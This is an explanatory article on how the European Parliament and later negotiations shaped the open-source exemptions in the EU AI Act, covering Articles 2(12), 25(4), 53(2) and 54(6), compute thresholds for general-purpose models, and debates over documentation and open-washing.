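# The European Parliament and the open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

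## What the AI Act regulates and how it was made

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, places heavy duties on those who supply AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or surgery, and has separate rules for the large models behind chatbots. Several of its provisions exempt open-source AI from some of these rules. Whether AI counts as open source depends on its licence. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's recitals, a free and open-source licence lets people share software, data or models openly, and lets users access, use, modify and redistribute them. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation, but cannot override them.

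The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each drew up their own version. The three institutions then negotiated a common text in closed talks known as trilogues. The open-source exemption first appeared in Parliament's version of June 2023. By then the Council had already tried to bring open-source AI under the law.

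### How developers build and share open AI

EleutherAI's 2023 paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* describes open development. It is a lobbying paper by six organisations, including the code platform GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but its technical part is uncontroversial. A model turns an input into an output. Developers choose its architecture and train it on data, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An AI system consists of a model and the deployment software that feeds it inputs and handles its outputs.

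EleutherAI's work illustrates the difference between components, models and AI systems. EleutherAI, which began as a grassroots community of researchers, published an 800-gigabyte text dataset called The Pile, a software library for training language models, and a language model called GPT-NeoX-20B, with about 20 billion weights. A recruitment firm might download the model, train it further on old job applications and build it into a program that sorts CVs. In this case, the dataset and the library are components, GPT-NeoX-20B is the model, and the CV sorter is the AI system. The boundary between component and model is less clear than this example suggests, because a model is itself part of the system around it. Parliament's exemption covered "components" but did not define the word, and the six organisations first asked for a clear definition.

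Open work of this kind often has many authors. In 2023 Hugging Face hosted over 250,000 models and 50,000 datasets. Of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub that year, nine belonged to individuals, nine to academic groups and start-ups, and two to large technology companies. In BigScience, a year-long project, more than 1,200 researchers in over 30 working groups trained BLOOM, a multilingual model, on a French public supercomputer. People outside the project then adapted BLOOM to new languages and built a chat system on it. Adapting a model costs a fraction of what the original training cost, so improvements by outsiders build on one another.

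The AI Act borrows its structure from product safety law. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) ties the rules for high-risk AI to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for regulating goods. Such a scheme needs one responsible maker, which the Act calls the "provider". Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of the article.

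This works well for a car manufacturer, but it is harder to say who among BigScience's 1,200 researchers would be the provider of BLOOM. EleutherAI is easier to identify, but it has no contract with the recruitment firm, earns nothing from the CV sorter and probably does not know it exists. It also cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

A good argument against exempting open-source developers entirely is that the companies using their models may need information from them. Source code is usually enough to explain what ordinary software does, but EleutherAI and the other open-source signatories conceded that an AI system's behaviour also depends on its training data and training method, which inspecting the finished product does not reveal. The recruitment firm may therefore need facts that only EleutherAI has, and if the law places no duties on EleutherAI, the firm may be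 unable to meet its own. Most of the later dispute is about how much upstream developers should owe to those who use their work.

### Measuring the size of a model

The Act also sorts models by scale, and its main yardstick is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

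Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, assuming 500 billion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Doubling either the model or the data doubles the result. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation includes only those.

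The Act uses compute to identify models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable or most widely used general-purpose models.

### Risk levels, and putting free things on the market

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission describes on its public guide page, *AI Act*. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk systems are allowed but carry the heaviest duties. The Commission's examples include exam scoring, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and CV-sorting software. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems are classed as minimal risk, and the Act leaves them largely unregulated.

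These levels depend on how the AI is used. The recruitment firm's CV sorter is high-risk, but the same model would not be in a program that suggests recipes. A general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different systems, has no single use to classify, so the final Act covers these models in a separate chapter.

Most duties begin when a provider places a system or general-purpose model on the market. In the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces, this means first making it available in the Union, and making available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it. Article 3 does not define commercial activity. The term presumably covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service, but not a student who uploads a weekend project. A non-profit laboratory that relies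 on computing donated by technology companies is harder to classify.

An AI system can also come under the Act when someone "puts it into service" by supplying it directly to the user for first use or by starting to use it for their own purposes. The supply or use need not be commercial. A public hospital that builds a triage tool from free components for its own wards has put a system into service, even though it sells nothing. This rule does not cover models, which come under the Act when they are placed on the market.

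The Act does not apply to systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes development work before a product reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That mattered more to open-source developers than to most, since they tend to publish early and learn from what users report. The six organisations asked for the Act to allow limited real-world testing.

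### The two drafts before Parliament's

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI. It had no provision on open source and little need for one, because it also had no special rules for general-purpose AI. BusinessEurope (2022), the employers' federation, later cited the lack of such rules in arguing against the Council, as the Commission's own interpretation of a risk-based law. Under the proposal, the recruitment firm would have had duties for its CV sorter, but EleutherAI would have had none of the high-risk duties, because it had published a model with no particular purpose.

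In May 2022, national officials in the Council discussed a French draft with a new definition of general-purpose systems, which covered systems on the market "in the form of open source software", as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported. The position that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022 also applied the definition however the provider released the system, "including as open source software". The ministers did not settle how the high-risk rules would apply to general-purpose systems. Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explained that the rules would not apply directly. The Commission would later specify how they applied in an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, after a detailed impact assessment.

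On 24 August 2022, Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022). He thought the Council was about to take an "unusual, and harmful" step, a phrase that Open Future's *Brookings warns about chilling effects on Open Source AI development* (2022) quoted for European readers. According to Slashdot's summary, Engler argued that open-source developers would have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. If a company then deployed their model and something went badly wrong, the company might sue them to try to shift the blame. Developers could therefore stop contributing, which would leave general-purpose AI to the large technology companies and close off research that the public needs to understand it. Engler preferred the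 Council's earlier approach, which exempted open-source AI until someone used it for a high-risk application.

The point about cost is stronger, because documentation and testing are expensive and a volunteer project has no sales to pay for them. Engler raised the lawsuit only as a possibility. He was also responding to a draft. By December the Council had deferred the actual duties to the implementing act, so nobody could say how heavy they would be for open-source developers or anyone else. On 5 December BusinessEurope complained that the knock-on effect on open source was unknown and asked for an impact assessment first. Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) called for rules tailored to the sharing of open-source tools, because one general-purpose model can have many different uses.

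In November, Engler (2022) made the broader argument in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that the EU had "tunnel vision" because it focused on one emerging type of model and too little on how high-risk AI is deployed. But ChatGPT was released at the end of that month, and general-purpose models became the most discussed part of the Act.

### From Parliament's vote to the law in force

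Parliament's committees for the internal market and consumer protection and for civil liberties led the work. On 11 May 2023 they adopted a report with 771 amendments. Open Future noted that it exempted open-source components but not "foundation models", then the term for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. The full Parliament followed on 14 June, voting 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache were the rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament. Tudorache then asked to send the file back to committee, the formal step that opens negotiations, according to Parliament's minutes, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

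Those negotiations ended on 9 December 2023 with a deal that included a partial exemption for open-source general-purpose models. In the table, the later steps up to publication come from the European Sources Online chronology, and the start date of the model duties comes from the European Commission (2025).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position |
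| 11 May 2023 | Parliament's committees adopt their report |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the final text |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication; the Act enters into force on 1 August |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
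| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the model duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |

The last two dates are new. The EU postponed both sets of high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, less support than the original Act had received, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before enforcement of the model duties began.

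The European Union's 2026 regulation amending the AI Act leaves most of the open-source rules unchanged. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists four provisions with open-source exemptions: Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6). Of these, the regulation reissues only the main part of Article 25(4), which requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the maker needs. Suppliers who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence remain exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model.

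The 2026 regulation adds breaches of Article 25(4) to the list of offences that carry fines. EleutherAI does not risk these fines for its training library, but a laboratory that publishes a general-purpose model under an open licence appears to, once someone builds the model into a high-risk system and the postponed rules start to apply. The regulation does not specify how such a laboratory should sign a written agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

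A new ban has a more immediate effect, because Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems only if they avoid the banned practices, among other conditions. Each new ban therefore narrows the exemption without changing its wording. The latest, which applies from 2 December 2026, is on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems built for that purpose and those that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. An open-source image generator can fall into the second group as easily as a commercial one. Recital 12 of the amending regulation makes some allowance for how a system was released, "such as open-source releases", when determining which corrective measures the provider can reasonably be required to take after users get round the safeguards.

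## The exemption for open-source systems and components

An early version of Article 2(12) appears in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), which Axel Voss steered. Legal Affairs was one of five committees that advised the two in charge of the Act, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2023). Under the Legal Affairs text, the Act would not apply to open-source AI systems until someone put them into service or made them available for payment. Payment could be for the system itself, for access to it as an online service or for technical support.

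The committee based its argument on liability, writing that people who use open-source software normally do so at their own risk, but that a company selling the same software as a service may remain liable. It wanted AI developers to be able to work on those terms, so whoever put an open-source system into service would take over the provider's obligations. The committee also cited Commission research finding that open-source software contributes €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP.

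Under the committee's exemption, volunteers could have published a finished CV sorter for free, and the recruitment firm that started using it would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The committee did not list uses for which the exemption would lapse, and had little need to, because the exemption ended as soon as anyone put the system into use. The exemption also covered trained models of any size. The opinion dates from September 2022, more than two months before the release of ChatGPT.

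### Parliament's rule of June 2023

The lead committees kept the GDP figure and the interest in payment, but they moved the exemption from systems to components. Article 2(5e) of Parliament's adopted text, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, exempted "AI components provided under free and open-source licences" from the Act. The exemption did not apply to the extent that a provider placed a component on the market or put it into service as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. It excluded foundation models entirely.

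The transparency duties applied to systems that interact with people, recognise emotions, categorise people by their biometric data or generate deepfakes, as Paul Keller explained in Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023). Providers of systems that interact with people had to make sure those people knew they were dealing with AI. For the other three kinds, whoever used the system had to inform people.

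The phrase "to the extent" seems to mean that a component could be exempt for one person but not for another. If a company built an open-source library into a high-risk product, the company was responsible for the whole product, including the library, while the copy in the library's own repository stayed exempt.

Parliament added three recitals to explain the rule. Recital 12a stated the rule's purpose, to encourage AI development by small companies, researchers and individuals, and repeated the range of €65 billion to €95 billion. The range is weak support for this rule because it covers open-source software as a whole and does not measure what the Act would have cost the people who write AI components. In the copy of the final Act published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, Recital 102 still mentions "significant growth opportunities for the Union economy" but omits the range.

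Recital 12b dealt with publication. Developing components together, or posting them on an open repository such as GitHub, would not count as placing them on the market or putting them into service. However, a developer's activity might be commercial if it involved:

- charging a price for the component, except between micro-enterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff);
- charging for technical support;
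- running a software platform through which the developer makes money from other services;
- using personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

A company that gave away a library to attract customers to its cloud platform would probably have been acting commercially under this list.

Recital 12c exempted the developers of open-source components from duties towards the companies that build on their work. For library developers, this was probably the most valuable part of the exemption. The Act's duties fall mainly on those who supply AI systems, and a library is not a system, so they had few other duties to be exempted from. The recital also encouraged developers of open-source components to publish documentation such as model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its limits.

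### Reactions to the draft

The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that promotes free software, welcomed the committee vote of May 2023. In FSFE's *EU Parliament wants to protect Free Software in AI regulation* (2023), policy consultant Alexander Sander argued that responsibility should fall on "the companies that profit from it on the market" rather than on developers. He wanted the same principle in two other EU laws then under negotiation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive.

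FSFE said the exemption covered non-profit organisations and projects up to the size of a micro-enterprise. FSFE's *EU* (2023), published after the plenary vote, called it "far-reaching". But Article 2(5e) mentions neither size nor non-profit status, and micro-enterprises appear only in recital 12b, in the exception for charging a price. The rule was more generous to large companies than FSFE suggested, because a free library from Google could qualify. It was also less generous to charities, whose chatbots would still have had transparency duties.

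ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, doubted that responsibility could simply pass down the supply chain. In *AIA Trilogue Topics*, Muller and Rebrean gave the example of an open dataset that does not represent the population well. If the dataset's creators have no obligations, the fault can pass into a high-risk system and lead to discrimination. The company that builds the system is still responsible for it, but may be unable to repair a dataset that it did not collect. Muller and Rebrean thought that making exempted components comply could take a "significant (if not impossible) effort", which would make the components less attractive to companies. Their argument is good for data and trained models but weaker for ordinary code, which the company can inspect and test for itself.

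Muller and Rebrean called the rule a "blanket exemption", which is an exaggeration given its exceptions. They wanted any exemption to come with a strict definition of components, a separate decision on each of the Act's duties, and a way to intervene when a component became too risky to stay exempt. At a minimum, they suggested applying Parliament's Article 4a to open-source components. That article would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow general principles such as fairness and human oversight. The final Act has no such article, and Article 2(12) provides no way to withdraw the exemption from a particular system.

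Keller complained that the exemption covered almost nothing. He saw "very little room" for AI systems that are not foundation models and do not interact directly with people, and he doubted that the rule covered more than components that do nothing on their own. He was right about chatbots, which were getting most of the attention in 2023, but many other AI systems fit that description, such as programs that count birds in photographs or find faulty parts on a production line. Keller also expected open-source developers to face a "significant regulatory burden". That fits the duties on foundation models much better than the transparency duties, since telling people that they are talking to a machine takes little effort.

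In July 2023 Open Future, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and LAION, a non-profit that publishes large AI datasets, asked the negotiators to improve the text. The six organisations found recitals 12a to 12c helpful. Their main requests concerned lighter rules for open foundation models, the definition of a component, repositories and testing.

The coalition and its opponents agreed that the definition was unclear. Muller and Rebrean pointed out that "component" could cover source code, datasets, models or training processes. The meaning of "open source" was also unsettled for AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, had begun work on one for AI only that June.

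The coalition wanted the Act to make clear that collaborative development and posting on public repositories are not commercial activities and create no duties towards downstream companies. EleutherAI and the other signatories pointed to a precedent in the 2019 Copyright Directive, which exempts open-source development platforms from the expectation that they filter uploads.

The coalition's request on testing was about demos, which let people without technical skills try out a model and look for faults. Hugging Face hosted 50,000 of them in 2023. Article 2(5d) of Parliament's text left real-world testing out of the research exemption. According to Open Future, Parliament added this limit because civil society groups feared that organisations would run "pilot projects" on the public without the Act's safeguards. The coalition accepted that a loophole was a danger and asked only for limited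 testing to be allowed.

The final Act gives little relief here, since Article 2(8) keeps the limit on real-world testing. Under the definition in Article 3, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, such testing does not count as placing a system on the market if it meets the conditions for regulatory sandboxes or for supervised trials. This helps companies with compliance departments more than volunteers who host demos.

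### From components back to systems

Article 2(12) exempts "AI systems released under free and open-source licences", returning to the Legal Affairs committee's word "systems". As in Parliament's draft, the exemption does not cover high-risk systems or those that fall under Article 5 (the bans) or Article 50 (the transparency duties).

The change helps people who publish finished programs. The developers of an open-source bird counter are now clearly exempt, whereas under the draft they would have had to argue that a whole program is a "component". But they gain very little, because the exemption excludes high-risk, banned and limited-risk systems, and the Act places almost no duties on the minimal-risk systems that remain. One of the few general duties the exemption can lift is AI literacy, which originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI. The European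 Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since reduced this to taking measures to support AI literacy. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited", which seems fair.

Component developers lost their general exemption. They are now exempt only from the written agreements required by Article 25(4), and the European Commission's *Article 25* shows that this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Recital 89* keeps most of recital 12c, including the encouragement to write model cards. Library developers therefore lost mostly certainty, since the written agreement was the main duty they might have faced.

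Parliament had written that posting a component on a repository would not count as placing it on the market. *Recital 103* is weaker, providing only that posting a component does not "in itself, constitute a monetisation". Free supply can still be commercial, so a start-up that posts its chatbot on GitHub to attract investors may have placed it on the market even if it earns nothing from it.

The test of monetisation became stricter. Recital 103 lists nearly the same activities as recital 12b of the draft, and it still makes an exception for transactions between micro-enterprises. But in the draft these activities "might" show that a developer was acting commercially, while recital 103 denies the open-source exceptions to any component that its supplier monetises. Under recital 103, a consultancy that maintains a free library and sells support for it would lose the relief in Article 25(4).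 It is uncertain how firmly this rule binds, because neither Article 2(12) nor Article 25(4) mentions money and a recital cannot override an article. Recital 103 also refers only to components, so it is even less clear that selling support for a complete open-source system would end its exemption under Article 2(12).

The coalition got its definition in Recital 103, which defines components as the software and data of an AI system, including models, tools, services and processes. This is very broad, and far from the strict definition that ALLAI wanted. The meaning of a free and open-source licence is also in a recital. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website for public administrations, notes that Article 25(4) uses the term "without further explanation".

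### A library, a medical device and a chatbot

Suppose volunteers publish an object-recognition library, and a company builds it into a tumour-detecting scanner that is classified as a high-risk system. Another group releases a chatbot under an open licence. The table shows each party's obligations under the two texts, excluding any that apply to the model inside the chatbot.

| | Parliament's draft, June 2023 | Law in force |
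|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with the library | No duties, but encouragement to document it | The same |
| Company with the scanner | All high-risk duties for the whole device, including the library | The same, from 2 August 2028 |
| Whoever supplies the chatbot as a provider | Must ensure that users know it is a machine | The same, and must mark generated text in machine-readable form |

The company has the hardest task. It cannot demand an agreement from the volunteers, so it has to test and document the library itself. If the volunteers begin to sell support, recital 103 suggests that they and the company must sign an agreement, unless both are micro-enterprises. The company may get some relief if its product's own safety laws already give equal protection. Under an article that Eduverse reproduces, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it will limit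 for such products.

It is harder to say who the chatbot's provider is. Volunteers who post the code as a hobby probably do not place it on the market. They might still be putting it into service, which need not be commercial, if a professional user gets it directly from them. Recital 12b of the draft would have ruled this out, at least for components, but the final text does not. A museum that adapts the chatbot and runs it on its website under its own name is clearly a provider and has to tell visitors that they are talking to a machine.

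Suppose a start-up had released the chatbot commercially and a recruitment firm turns it into a tool for screening applicants. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but Article 25(2) requires the start-up to cooperate by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. The open-source exception in Article 25(4) applies only to that paragraph, so the start-up could owe substantial work to a company it has never dealt with. It can avoid this by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its chatbot into a high-risk system. The documentation is probably a better place for that statement than the licence, because a licence that forbids such changes may no longer count as free and open-source.

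## The partial exemption for open-source general-purpose models

Parliament gave open-source foundation models no exemption. The last sentence of Article 2(5e) excluded them from the exemption for components, and a new Article 28b placed duties on anyone who supplied one, even under a free and open-source licence. The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition sets no minimum size. EleutherAI and the other five organisations in the open-source coalition estimated that several hundred openly available models met it in 2023.

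Under Article 28b, the provider of a foundation model had to:

- identify and reduce the dangers it could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law;
- train only on datasets whose sources and possible biases it had examined;
- test the model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life;
- follow standards for saving energy, once these existed, and make it possible to log the model's energy use;
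- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies building on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models that generate text, images, audio or video also had to make sure users knew they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against unlawful output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

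The provider had to meet these requirements before making the model available on the market or putting it into service. But according to recital 12b, posting an open-source component on a public repository counted as neither. Open Future pointed out the conflict on the day of the committee vote. The recital could have helped explain when the duties in Article 28b began, but it covered only "components", and Parliament had just excluded foundation models from the exemption for components. A laboratory that uploaded its weights to Hugging Face could not have known whether the article applied to it.

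### Objections from open-source developers

The coalition considered the duty to have a quality management system the biggest obstacle. Such a system usually measures work against the requirements of a final product, and it needs staff who know both the law and the technology. A typical volunteer project has neither such requirements nor such staff. Parliament had softened this duty by letting providers "experiment" in how they fulfilled it, but did not explain what that allowed.

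The objection to keeping records for ten years is harder to answer. EleutherAI was an informal group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and nobody in such a group can promise that it will exist in a decade. Energy logging was difficult because open projects usually train on other people's computers. EleutherAI reported that its cloud providers treated some energy figures as proprietary. Parliament could have solved this by placing the duty on the cloud companies.

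The coalition also feared that it would have to pay outside auditors. This objection is weaker, since Article 28b mentioned independent experts only as an example of an appropriate method. The coalition was also willing to accept the paragraph that mentioned them for all foundation models.

EleutherAI's main example was Pythia, a set of language models it had released in April 2023 for research into how models learn. It trained eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on two datasets each. It saved 154 checkpoints, or partly trained copies, of each of these 16 models, for a total of 2,464. With other variants, EleutherAI counted over 5,000 models. It argued that under Parliament's text each would need its own documentation, testing and reporting, as if it were a separate commercial product, and that it could not do such a project again.

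This was a worst-case reading. Article 28b did not specify whether a checkpoint counts as a separate model. A sensible regulator would probably have accepted one file for the whole set, but EleutherAI could not have been certain of that.

### The proposal for two tiers

The coalition asked for only a partial exemption. It proposed baseline duties for all foundation models and further duties for those that companies deploy commercially or that pass a threshold set by the AI Office. Keller had suggested much the same in May. The table compares the proposal with the final Act's rules for open-source models without systemic risk.

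| Duty in Article 28b | Coalition's proposal | Final Act, for open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks | All models | No such duty |
| Examine training data for bias | All models | No such duty |
| Write documentation for companies building on the model | All models | Exempt, but some information must be public |
| Summarise training data | All generative models, copyrighted material only | Required, for all training content |
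| Test performance and safety | Upper tier only | No such duty |
| Log energy use | Upper tier only | No such duty |
| Run a quality management system | Upper tier only | No such duty |
| Register in an EU database | Upper tier only | No such duty |

Open-source developers therefore got more relief than the coalition had asked for, except on training data.

### The negotiations of autumn 2023

The negotiators dealt with foundation models during Spain's presidency of the Council. Whether to regulate the models' developers was among the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the talks, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the resulting deal. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for these models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", in which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards,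 with no penalties at first. The three countries needed only one more to block the Act in the Council.

Two companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, publicly argued for a similar approach, in which the Act would regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves. Mistral, a Paris start-up, had released its first model under an open licence that September. One of its founding advisers was Cédric O, who had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. Aleph Alpha was Germany's best-known developer of language models.

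These facts are public, but the claim that the companies persuaded their governments is an inference. The best evidence for this is that France changed its position. It had brought general-purpose AI into the Council's draft in 2022, before Mistral existed. However, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that national governments' views were already diverging by December 2022, and France and Germany had an obvious interest in protecting their own AI industries.

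There is even less evidence that Mistral's lobbying produced the open-source exemption. Self-regulation would have helped closed models as much as open ones. Parliament had already exempted open-source components, and the coalition was lobbying too. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quotes Euractiv's account of the compromise, which does not attribute the exemption to any company or government.

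The last round of talks opened on 6 December and ended on the night of 8 to 9 December. By 7 December the negotiators had provisionally agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and additional duties for those with systemic risk. France, Germany and Italy had therefore failed to secure self-regulation. Open-source models with public parameters would be exempt from the Act, except for its rules on copyright, training-data summaries, systemic risk and responsibilities along the supply chain.

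### The exemption in the final Act

Article 53(1) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to companies that build the model into their systems, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers from the first two duties. Article 54(6) also frees them from appointing a representative in the EU, which providers based elsewhere, such as the American group EleutherAI, would otherwise have to do.

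The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the other two duties remain because publishing a model's weights does not reveal what its developer trained it on, or whether the developer respected copyright. The copyright policy has to cover opt-outs, which authors and publishers use to exclude their works from automated data mining.

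To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The guidelines require the usage information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build the model into a system. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They exclude several licences that developers often call open. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement for certain commercial uses or extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama models do not qualify because Meta's licences require such permission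 for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, although almost no company is that large.

The guidelines are less clear about bans on harmful uses. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use except those that ensure attribution and sharing on the same or comparable terms. A later one permits safety terms that are proportionate and do not discriminate. BigScience released BLOOM under a "responsible AI" licence, which lists forbidden uses. BLOOM would probably qualify under the later paragraph but not the earlier one.

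The Commission also applies the monetisation test from recital 103, although Article 53(2) does not mention money. Charging commercial users while academics use the model for free counts as monetisation. So does offering the model only on a website that charges for access or shows paid advertisements. But a provider may sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the basic model remains free and usable without them. This suits companies like Mistral, which can offer a better model for sale alongside a free one. It is also more generous than recital 103, which treats paid technical support as monetisation.

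### Whether Pythia counts as a general-purpose model

The exemption matters only to providers whose models count as general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model normally does if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. EleutherAI trained Pythia-12B, the largest model in the set, on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

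Training Pythia-12B took about a fifth of the compute at which the Commission would normally count a model as general-purpose. The smaller Pythia models used less, so none of them would normally count, and EleutherAI would not need a copyright policy or a training-data summary for them. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, which Pythia-12B exceeds, but raised it after deciding that models trained purely for research by academic groups and non-profits were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. For a project like Pythia, the higher threshold matters more than the Article 53(2) exemption, which would leave the copyright and training-data obligations in place.

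Whether a model exceeds the threshold depends as much on the amount of training data as on the model's size. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, a twentieth of Pythia-12B's, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That puts its training compute at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold.

EleutherAI cannot be completely certain that Pythia does not count as a general-purpose model. The guidelines quote recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general, and Pythia-12B has 12 billion parameters. The Commission also allows for exceptions on both sides of its threshold. If Pythia did count, EleutherAI would have until 2 August 2027 to comply, because it released the models before the duties began.

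People who adapt someone else's model also face few obligations. According to the European Commission, they become providers only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Even then, they have to document only their own changes.

### Whether the exemption rewards secrecy

Keller, who had wanted lighter rules for open models, disliked the result. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), he argued that the two tiers already gave open-source developers enough flexibility. He said the extra exemption released them from documentation that any well-run project would write anyway, so open models could end up less well documented than closed ones. He expected companies to use open licences to avoid transparency, and wanted the negotiators to limit the exemption to AI systems.

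He was right about the wording of the law. The provider of a closed model must record how it trained and tested the model, the results of its evaluations, and the energy used. It must also tell companies building on the model where the training data came from and how it was selected. Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers from both duties. The gap is smaller for high-risk systems, because the open-source exception in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. Once the high-risk rules apply, a recruitment firm that builds a CV sorter on an open model could therefore ask for this information in its written agreement with the model's provider.

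The incentive that Keller feared seems weak. To avoid writing two sets of documents, a company would have to release its weights and let competitors use them for free. Anyone can also test an open model directly, whereas much of a closed provider's documentation goes only to the authorities or to business customers.

Evidence from the training-data summaries, which both kinds of provider must publish, mostly goes against him. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a way to assess them. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, the researchers' article in Tech Policy Press, discusses five summaries. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, while the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025)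 found no meaningful summaries for two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, or for Mistral's 3-series models, which Mistral had released under an open licence.

Five summaries are a small sample, and developers who publish early are probably the most conscientious. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since found 80 summaries, many vague or incomplete, and lists 46 models without one. It cites Euractiv as reporting that the AI Office is investigating. None of this directly tests Keller's claim, which was about the documents that open-source providers no longer have to write.

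The consultancy inno3 makes a related complaint about "open-washing", which means calling a model open while withholding important freedoms or information. In *Open source and AI*, it correctly points out that the Act's definition guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. The guidelines do not change this, and a summary of the training data does not provide access to the data themselves.

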